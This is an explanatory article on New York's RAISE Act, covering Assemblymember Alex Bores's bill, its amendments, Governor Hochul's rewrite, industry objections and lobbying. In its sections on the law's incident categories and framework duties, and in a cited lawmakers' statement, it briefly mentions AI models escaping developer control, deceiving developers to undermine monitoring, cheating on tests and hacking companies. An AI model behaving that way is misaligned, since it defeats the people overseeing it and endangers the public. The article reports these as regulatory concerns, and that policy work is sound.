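# Alex Bores and New York's RAISE Act: the bill, the dispute over it and the 2026 campaign

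## The bill Alex Bores wrote and how it passed the legislature

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that sets safety duties for the companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly from Manhattan, introduced it in March 2025. His original text required yearly audits and protected employees who report dangers, but both provisions were removed before the legislature passed the bill that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature largely rewrite it, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

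Bores has served in the Assembly since January 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and spent almost five years at the data-analytics company Palantir, starting as a data scientist and later leading a large part of its government business, as he recounts in *The RAISE Act*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He quit over the company's work with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025).

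### A vetoed Californian bill as the starting point

The model for the RAISE Act was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By January 2025, Bores had a draft that revived some of its ideas. "Parts of the criticism were in good faith," he said of the fight over SB 1047 in *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, an MIT Technology Review article carried by Government Technology.

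Bores kept the safety plans and audits from SB 1047. He left out the public computing cluster and the new state board that would have updated the bill's definitions. He also dropped the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", which critics had said would harm open-source models because a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else holds. In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, Bores said he had also exempted universities and added protection for smaller companies, and he called the result "simplified and streamlined". Wiener introduced an even narrower bill that winter, SB 53. It included employee protections and a computing cluster but did not yet require safety reporting, so for a few months the New York bill was the more demanding of the two.

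Bores justified the bill partly by the size of the danger. In his memo accompanying it, he cited a 2023 survey in which, by his account, a third to a half of top AI researchers saw a 10% chance that an AI system could go rogue and endanger humanity. He wrote that the bill was meant only to lower the odds that AI, "intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all".

The other reason was that a legal minimum would stop any of the big companies from profiting by rushing ahead and skimping on safety. He told City & State that most of them were already close to meeting the bill's terms and had seen one or two drafts of it. If they were as close as he said, the law would have changed little on the day it took effect, but it would have mattered later, when a company under pressure from its rivals wanted to drop a promise it had made voluntarily.

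Some supporters of AI regulation disliked the bill's focus on catastrophe. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told MIT Technology Review that defining harm by the most extreme cases overlooks workplace surveillance, injuries from work speeds set by algorithms and the strain data centers put on power grids. Bores did not dispute that these harms are real, and he had other bills to address some of them, including one on automated decisions that affect consumers and one that would make developers strictly liable for any harm their systems caused.

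### Which models and which companies

In the AI industry, a frontier model usually means one at the leading edge of what AI can do. A statute needs a definition a lawyer can check, and Bores took the thresholds from the final version of SB 1047, as MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) points out. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (a hundred trillion trillion) at a compute cost above $100 million. These operations are the arithmetic needed to repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, during training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated tenth as many. Bores said in January 2025 that he was not targeting any existing model.

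The March 5 text of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, whatever it cost, because a test of size alone would miss small models that inherit the abilities of large ones. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one until it performs similarly. AI companies make the cheap versions of their flagship models this way, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing it with ChatGPT's answers.

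The duties, however, fell almost entirely on a "large developer", meaning one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, with at least one of them costing more than $5 million. This limited the reach of the distillation clause. A company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model, and nothing on other frontier models, would have had none of these duties. The clause would still have covered a large developer's cheap distilled models, with the same duties as for its flagship.

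### The duties in the text of March 5, 2025

The bill's requirements all depend on its definition of "critical harm", which is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's frontier model. The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with limited human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If another person committed the harm, the March text held the developer responsible only if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

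Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put in place a written safety and security protocol. This document had to describe:

- the company's protections against critical harm
- its cybersecurity, including against sophisticated attackers
- how it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and for the ways others could misuse or modify it
- which senior staff answer for compliance

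The developer had to publish the protocol with redactions for material such as trade secrets, give the state attorney general the full version on request, and review the protocol every year. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

Besides having a plan, the developer had to implement appropriate safeguards, and the bill prohibited deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". This was the bill's strongest provision because it could keep a product off the market, while the other duties concerned documents, reports or people. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except as needed for training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a lab could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only internally.

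Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of one or having good reason to believe one had occurred. Four kinds of event could qualify: a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use. An event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which would have excluded most everyday malfunctions.

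Two further duties addressed the problem that a company mostly reports on itself. Every year the developer had to hire an independent auditor, give the auditor access to its unredacted files, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer and its contractors also could not silence or punish an employee for telling the company or the attorney general about company activities that the employee had reasonable cause to believe posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. The protection applied even if the company was breaking no law, and it covered contractors, unpaid safety advisors and corporate officers. A company that retaliated faced a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee, payable to that employee.

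The last duty applied to companies that were not yet large developers but would become so through a planned training run. They had to write and publish a protocol before training began, but could leave out the sections on testing because there was no model yet to test.

### What the June bill dropped

New York reprints a bill under a new letter each time its sponsors amend it. The Assembly bill became print A on May 16 and print B on June 9, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025), a copy of the legislature's record. Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic senator from Brooklyn, carried the companion bill in the Senate. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) lists its print A on June 3 and its print B also on June 9.

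The large cuts came in print B of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which removed the audits, the employee protections and the duty before training. Print A from the New York State Senate, six days earlier, still had all three, although a newcomer now had only to send its protocol to the state and no longer to publish it. In May the two sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, had still been promising most of what was cut. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, they listed four responsibilities for AI companies, and the June bill kept two of them, the safety plan and the disclosure of incidents.

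Print B also made critical harm harder to establish. The model now had to act with "no meaningful human intervention", whereas the earlier text had allowed "limited" intervention. Harm done by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or lessened the harm. The bill now covered distilled models only if their compute cost exceeded $5 million, and it counted only the final training run toward that cost, excluding the company's spending on experiments along the way.

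A few changes strengthened the bill. The testing section had to address whether a model could evade its developer's control, a point already in the Senate's print A. Developers had to send protocols and incident reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services as well as to the attorney general. The ban on deployment and the 72-hour deadline did not change. But without auditors or employee protections, the attorney general would have had to judge compliance largely from the developers' own documents.

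It is harder to establish why the sponsors gave up these provisions, because the printed texts don't give reasons. In a June 24 radio interview, Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), Bores discussed how the amendments had curtailed his bill. Industry groups lobbied against the bill throughout the spring, and the amendments came three days before the vote. This suggests that the sponsors gave up the provisions to get the bill to the floor, but that is only an inference.

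### The penalties

The fines changed earlier. The March text let the attorney general seek up to 5% of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and up to 15% for each later one. A coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objected that this penalized the resources that drive AI research. The Senate's print A had fixed ceilings of $10 million and $30 million instead, and the June bill kept them. The fixed ceilings addressed the objection, whether or not the letter prompted them.

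The June bill set fines of $10 million and $30 million, which equal 5% and 15% of $200 million. Its fines were therefore lower than the earlier percentage-based ones for developers that spent more than $200 million on compute, and higher for those that spent less.

| Compute spent on frontier models | March text, first / later violation | June bill, first / later violation |
|---|---|---|
| Just over $100 million | $5 million / $15 million | $10 million / $30 million |
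| $200 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $500 million | $25 million / $75 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million / $150 million | $10 million / $30 million |

The change doubled the maximum for the smallest company the bill covered and cut it by four fifths for one that had spent $1 billion. The maximum would also no longer rise as training runs grew more expensive. The June bill added that it gave private citizens no right to sue, so only the attorney general could enforce it.

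### The vote of June 12, 2025

Both houses passed the bill on June 12. The Senate passed it first, and the Assembly then substituted the Senate's print B for its own identical text. The Assembly version's co-sponsors included Micah Lasher, who later ran against Bores for a seat in Congress. According to published counts, the vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Andrews also describes the Senate vote as near-unanimous in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

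Bores took questions on the Assembly floor for about an hour and a half. Jacob Blumencranz asked whether an AI system that brought down a plane with 87 passengers would fall short of critical harm, when a crash killing 110 would not. Bores answered that existing law already deals with liability after the fact, and that the number only determines which extreme cases developers should plan and test for. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said. His answer is a fair account of the protocol but a less complete one of the ban on deployment, which depends on the same number, so the ban would not have covered a model likely to kill 87 people.

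Other questions had less to do with the bill's text. Brian Maher asked whether someone who sorted company names in an Excel spreadsheet could face penalties for discrimination. Bores replied that sorting is not AI under the bill's definition, that a spreadsheet falls far below the compute threshold, and that the bill has no discrimination clauses. Lester Chang could imagine AI in marketing or fashion but said "I don't see deaths." Bores's main example of the danger was bioterrorism.

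Bores cited an opponent's estimate that a developer would need one full-time employee to comply. The estimate came from a memo apparently written by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. It was made by an outside analyst, not a company that would have to comply, though an opponent had little reason to understate the cost.

After the vote, an Assembly press release of June 13 still described a third-party review, which the passed text does not contain. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), released the day before, correctly described published protocols, disclosure of serious incidents and civil penalties, and did not mention an audit.

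The legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until December 9, almost six months later. A New York governor can sign a bill, veto it, or agree to sign it in exchange for a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first.

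## What Governor Hochul changed and what Bores kept

On December 9, 2025, the day the bill reached her, Hochul sent its sponsors a proposed chapter amendment that crossed out every line and substituted the text of a Californian law, SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer with *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, relying on two people who had read the proposal. Bloomberg Government reporters saw the document two days after she sent it and confirmed the resemblance in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

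Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 the winter before in a much narrower form. The version Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires the frontier model developers with the highest revenues to publish a safety framework and follow it, to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Most of the companies that New York wanted to regulate would have to obey it anyway from January 1, 2026.

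Hochul had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill, veto it or reach an agreement. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the talks soon stalled because she treated her proposal as a best offer and the legislators could not accept weakening the bill that much. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up her message as "Take it or leave it."

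### The case for copying California

Hochul argued for a common standard, saying that the law builds on California's, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lags behind (Schwartz, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). A developer that had already written a framework for California could publish much the same one for New York. The industry association Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

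The bill's supporters thought Hochul's proposal to copy California's SB 53 would do harm. One of Lapowsky's sources said SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor". If the second state to act adopts the same requirements as California, other states have less reason to go further.

Lapowsky adds that copying an AI safety law achieves less than copying a privacy law. A state's privacy law protects its own residents, so each new copy protects more people. SB 53 binds the company itself, so a New York copy would mainly have let a second attorney general punish the same failures.

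The supporters had the stronger argument. A common standard is a good reason to use the same definitions and forms, but the rules don't have to be equally strict, since a company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline.

### The claims about donors

Some people following the talks suspected that money had influenced Hochul. David Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had both recently held fundraisers for her. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Conway backs, had started advertising against Bores that same week, and one of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that it had scared her. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions."

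The bill's supporters gave money too. Bores held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and Dayen's sources suggested that she had delayed acting on the bill for months to collect from both sides.

None of this shows that a donation changed Hochul's position. The claims about her motives come from anonymous sources, and the one about the super PAC was presented as a guess. Dayen notes that Tech:NYC wanted the bill to look more like California's law, but Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording.

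### The compromise and the second bill

The sponsors eventually accepted California's text as the base, and Hochul accepted additions to it. She signed the June bill on December 19 based on that agreement.

The sponsors got back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also got a new state office funded by the developers and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, where Hochul had proposed a $1 million cap. Smaller wording changes made the safety plans more demanding. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" various risks, while the New York text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

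The amending bill set a stricter deadline than Hochul had described. In her signing memo, reproduced in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours began once a company had determined that an incident had occurred. Under the bill, they also begin when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot gain time by delaying that determination.

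Lawmakers introduced that bill in January 2026 as A9449 and S8828. Hochul signed S8828 in March, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on the 27th. S8828 repeals the whole June text and moves the starting date to January 1, 2027. The June bill was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On a plain reading, then, the June text, which Hochul had refused to accept, was in effect for about a week.

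The entries for the governor's proposal in this table rest on press accounts of it.

| | June bill | SB 53 | Governor's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Ban on unsafe deployment | Yes | No | No | No |
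| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or sooner if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine, first / later violation | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $1 million | $1 million / $1 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| Distilled models | Included above $5 million in compute cost | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule |
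| Internal use | Counted as deployment, so the ban applied | Risk summaries every three months | Risk summaries every three months | Risk summaries every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Enforcing office | Attorney general | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general | Attorney general; office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules |

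### What the final law requires

S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The casualty threshold is lower than in the June bill, but the list of crimes is shorter. The plane with 87 passengers that Jacob Blumencranz asked about in the Assembly would now exceed the threshold, but the threshold no longer determines whether a company may release a model.

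A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, responds to them, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. The company chooses its own thresholds, but it must comply with the framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't.

This partly provides the legal minimum Bores wanted, but a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

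The rules on internal use changed more than the table shows. The June bill's ban covered a lab's own use of a model, but in the final law, "deploy" means only making a model available to a third party. The framework must still cover the dangers of internal use, including a model getting around its overseers. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made of those dangers, but the law gives the state no power to stop the internal use.

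There are four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The other kind requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lapowsky overlooked this category when she reported that Hochul's wording would require disclosure only after harm had occurred, but she was right about stolen weights. The June bill required a developer to report a theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, while the final law doesn't require a report until someone is hurt.

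The public will see little of these reports. The law exempts them from New York's public records rules, and from 2028 the new office will publish only anonymized totals in a yearly report. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors still listed wider access to incident reports among their gains. They presumably meant access for other government agencies, with which the office may share the reports.

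The final law also goes furthest beyond both the June bill and SB 53 in its provisions on the office. Every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, although the penalty is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider new reporting requirements, so the legislature does not have to vote on each one.

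The amendment did not restore the audits or the employee protections that the sponsors had cut before the June vote. DWT's summary of the law lists a yearly independent audit, but neither the June bill nor the final law contains one. New York's law protects employees less than California's does. Bores's office believed that state labor law already covered most or all of the conduct addressed by the bill's employee protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). That belief helps explain why he had been willing to give them up.

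### A company with large models and little revenue

Suppose a start-up has spent $150 million on computing to train one model above 10^26 operations and earns $50 million a year. Under the June bill, it is a large developer and must meet every duty, including the ban on unsafe deployment. It faces fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

Under the final law, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, unless it belongs to a group whose combined revenue exceeds $500 million. When it releases a model, it must publish a basic transparency report that includes facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of its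 internal risks.

The RAISE Act itself provides no penalty if the start-up breaches these three duties. Section 1427 sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine the start-up for hiding an incident. She might try a remedy under another law, since section 1424 preserves those.

The revenue test can also cover companies that the June bill left out. The final law fully covers a company with $600 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations for $60 million. The June bill did not, because it required a compute cost above $100 million. This case will become more common as computing gets cheaper. But the change releases companies with strong investors and no product yet, even though a model's danger does not depend on whether its developer has customers.

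### "Watered down" or "the strongest law in the country"

City & State called the final law "watered down" in a headline, comparing it with the June bill. Gounardes told the same publication that it was "the strongest law in the country", comparing it with SB 53. Bores was more modest, saying the sponsors had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

The final law is much weaker than the June bill. The maximum fine for a first violation fell by nine tenths, to no more than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. More important, the final law dropped the state's power to act before anyone is harmed. The June bill would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, as the law firm Willkie (2025) pointed out, but Section 1427 of the final law provides only for fines. The office's new powers do not make up for this, because they mostly concern what companies must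 report.

There is a case for the weaker version. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, holds that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing specific tests or safeguards into law, but it is less convincing against the ban, which prescribed no method and set only a general standard of unreasonable risk. That standard would have been hard to apply, especially without auditors, but the attorney general could have brought a case under it.

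In December 2025, Gounardes's claim was mostly fair if the comparison was with California's SB 53. New York's law had a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that could make rules, but California's had the employee protections.

### Registration, Illinois and the RAISE Act 2.0

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On November 10, 2026, it opened the portal through which large frontier developers must register by January 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law names no companies, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney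 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

By then Illinois had gone further on independent audits, one of the points Bores had conceded. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

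At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731, a bill that would restore much of what New York had dropped. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions. State-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York. DIGIT could limit how much computing power a company uses for training or automated AI research, which goes well beyond anything in Bores's original text.

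The bill also returns to a spending threshold. It would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whether or not they had a product to sell. The start-up with $150 million of computing would still not be covered. Companies would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. New York's two-year legislative term ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

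Neither StateScoop nor BKReader reports that Bores had any part in the RAISE Act 2.0. BKReader mentions him only as a sponsor of a different law, signed on October 28, that restricts companion chatbots for minors. He was still working with Gounardes on frontier AI that autumn. Their joint statement of September 3, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. It shows that he shared the concern behind the new bill, but not that he helped write it.

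## The technology industry's objections, federal preemption and Bores's replies

Trade groups, venture capitalists and think tanks campaigned against the RAISE Act from May 2025 onward. Some of their objections concerned provisions that the sponsors removed on June 9. For example, Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) reprints a letter in which New York venture capitalists warned that yearly audits would delay new models because there were too few qualified AI auditors. This was a fair objection to the earlier text, but the June bill did not require audits. Other objections applied to the June bill, and a few still apply to the final law.

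### An undefined "unreasonable risk"

The June bill prohibited deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" but did not define "unreasonable". In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, written on behalf of the trade association NetChoice, Hedger (2025) called such standards "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with almost unlimited uses. A developer would have to guess before release which misuses were reasonably foreseeable, and might learn only in court that it had guessed wrong.

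The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, thought this was also a problem of democracy. Its commentary *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* points out that the bill contained no examples, metrics or probability thresholds, so the attorney general would in practice decide how safe a model must be. The commentary wrongly puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people instead of 100 and wrongly includes the audits, but its argument does not depend on those mistakes.

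Bores replied that AI companies had promised to write safety plans, but no law required "that they be reasonable, or that they are followed in practice". This explains why he wanted a standard, but not how strict it would be. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, gave a better defense in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", as it does under many laws. She would also have had to persuade a judge to accept her reading.

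The objection was still fair. Judges have long decided what counts as reasonable driving, but they have almost no experience deciding what risk of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable, so the first few rulings would have been hard to predict.

The final law dropped the ban and its undefined standard. A company now sets its own risk thresholds, and the attorney general can ask the easier question of whether it followed its own framework. Reason's concern about executive power fits the final law better than the June bill, because only the final law (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) lets an agency write rules.

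### Harm done by other people

Several groups said the bill would punish developers for other people's crimes. Hedger compared this to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter from trade groups and think tanks, said no developer could anticipate every misuse, especially of applications that other companies build on its model.

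The June bill had already limited developers' responsibility for other people's acts to those that were foreseeable and that better precautions could have prevented or lessened. It also gave victims no right to compensation. The attorney general could seek a fine or an injunction only if the developer broke one of its own duties, such as the duty to implement safeguards.

One objection was out of date. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), said on June 17 that the bill would take away the legal protections developers use to manage this risk. It probably meant a clause in the March text from the New York State Assembly that voided contract terms shifting liability to a developer's customers, but the June bill has no such clause.

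The opponents also proposed punishing harmful uses of AI instead of regulating its development. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended this approach in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. It works well for fraud or discrimination, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but much less well for an engineered epidemic. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, said in his introduction that prevention may be the only workable answer to irreversible harms.

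The final law doesn't fine developers for other people's misuse of their models, but it does require large frontier developers to plan for misuse. Their frameworks must cover the risk of a model giving expert-level help with weapons.

### Start-ups and open models

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, presented the bill as a threat to small companies. Its *Protect New York's Tech Economy* claimed that "every startup will eventually be covered", because the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life, including research.

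The network was right that spending accumulated, but wrong about the research, which the New York State Assembly's June text left out. More efficient training would bring fewer companies over the threshold, not more as the network said, because a developer could train an equally capable model for less money.

The network's memo to legislators went further, warning that teachers, students and domestic violence services could face legal trouble, as City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported. The RAISE Act could not have applied to such users, but the memo also attacked two other AI bills, which may have given the warning some basis.

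Bores mainly replied, correctly, that the bill covered only a very small group of companies with ample resources. But when City & State asked him about the memo, he did not address its arguments and instead attacked Andreessen Horowitz for hiring Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted in the death of a man on the New York subway.

A better argument concerned start-ups that the bill would never cover. Many of them build products on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Alliance (2025), a group of technology companies and universities, wrote that large developers might stop releasing such models, leaving start-ups to pay for an alternative or use a worse one. It predicted a "de facto ban on the release of large open source models".

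That prediction went too far, because the June bill banned a release only if the risk was unreasonable. But the bill would have burdened open models more, because a company that has published a model's weights can't monitor users or withdraw the model, as it could if it ran the model only on its own computers. Bores had dropped the shutdown requirement to protect open-source developers, but he could have removed this difference only by exempting them from the ban. That would have been hard to justify, because a model whose weights have been published stays available even if it turns out to be dangerous.

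The rewrite removed the ban for both open and closed models. Hochul also wrote in her signing memo, which DWT reproduces, that a developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows when someone unconnected with it has modified the model. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, Vanessa Day, the director of the American Innovators Network, thanked Hochul for recognizing "the unique needs of Little Tech".

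One of the AI Alliance's objections still applies to the final law. The group called computing power a bad proxy for risk, arguing that small, efficient models already compete with the largest ones. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops the distillation clause, which covered some of the smaller models.

### Withholding models from New York

R Street warned in its letter that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here". The AI Alliance predicted that providers of free open models would forbid New York companies to use them.

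Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) undercuts this argument. It says that an open-source developer cannot keep its model out of any state. The developer could forbid use in New York, but people would easily get around the prohibition and the developer might still be liable. If so, a developer would gain little by forbidding use there.

A company that sells access to a closed model could block New York customers more effectively. But it would lose a large market to avoid duties that one opponent estimated would require one full-time employee.

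Bores came closest to replying in August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers agreed to follow the European Union's AI Code of Practice. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) said the claim that developers could not follow such safeguards "was always a lie". The European example is good evidence that large companies can operate under safety rules, but weaker evidence that they would not withhold models from New York, because the code is voluntary and the European market is far larger.

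The final law makes companies even less likely to withhold their models from New York. Most of its duties already apply in California, so a company would save little by avoiding New York.

### Differing state laws and competition with China

NetChoice warned of a "patchwork" in which companies would have to follow different and perhaps contradictory rules in each state. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores, said that laws like his would slow American progress and "open the door for China", as Lapowsky reported.

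In a November 2025 op-ed, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) compared the bill to building codes: "They don't stop construction — they make sure what we build is safe." Wayne Spence leads a union of New York public employees. The comparison doesn't show how much the bill would have slowed AI development, but the trade groups' letters contain no estimate either. Because compliance would have required as few as one employee per company, the effect on competition with China would have been very small.

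Supporters of the bill also made an argument about China. One of Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal "let China off the hook" by dropping the distillation clause, because DeepSeek had reportedly used distillation to train its models. This claim was also weak, because the June bill's duties would have applied to DeepSeek only if its own spending had made it a large developer, and New York would have struggled to collect a fine from a company in China.

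When the legislature voted, SB 53 was not yet law, so the patchwork objection was mostly about laws that other states might pass. The objection became more concrete once California enacted SB 53, and the rewritten RAISE Act then met much of it by adopting California's definitions and most of its duties. Some differences remain, including New York's 72-hour deadline and its registration fees. Day still complained of "a growing patchwork" after the signing, and Illinois has since added its audit requirement.

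### What the opponents spent

The American Innovators Network spent the most on lobbying of any group whose figures are public. Transformer found that the network spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. Its contracts with lobbying firms were worth more than $250,000, and one included "hyperlocal activation services", such as online petitions and recruiting local people to speak up. Those contracts covered AI regulation in general, so not all of the money went toward fighting the RAISE Act.

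From June onward, the network also bought more than $100,000 of online advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google showed the network's ads on the RAISE Act over six million times, for almost $60,000. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were backing the push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

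The AI Alliance spent much less. Its ads, which began on November 23 while Hochul was considering the bill, warned that the RAISE Act would "stifle job growth". *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge on December 23, estimated that the ads cost $17,000 to $25,000 and could have reached more than two million people.

Field also reported that the Alliance's members included New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and other universities, alongside companies such as Meta and IBM. She asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern responded, and it had given no comment by publication. The universities' membership does not show that they approved the ads or opposed the bill.

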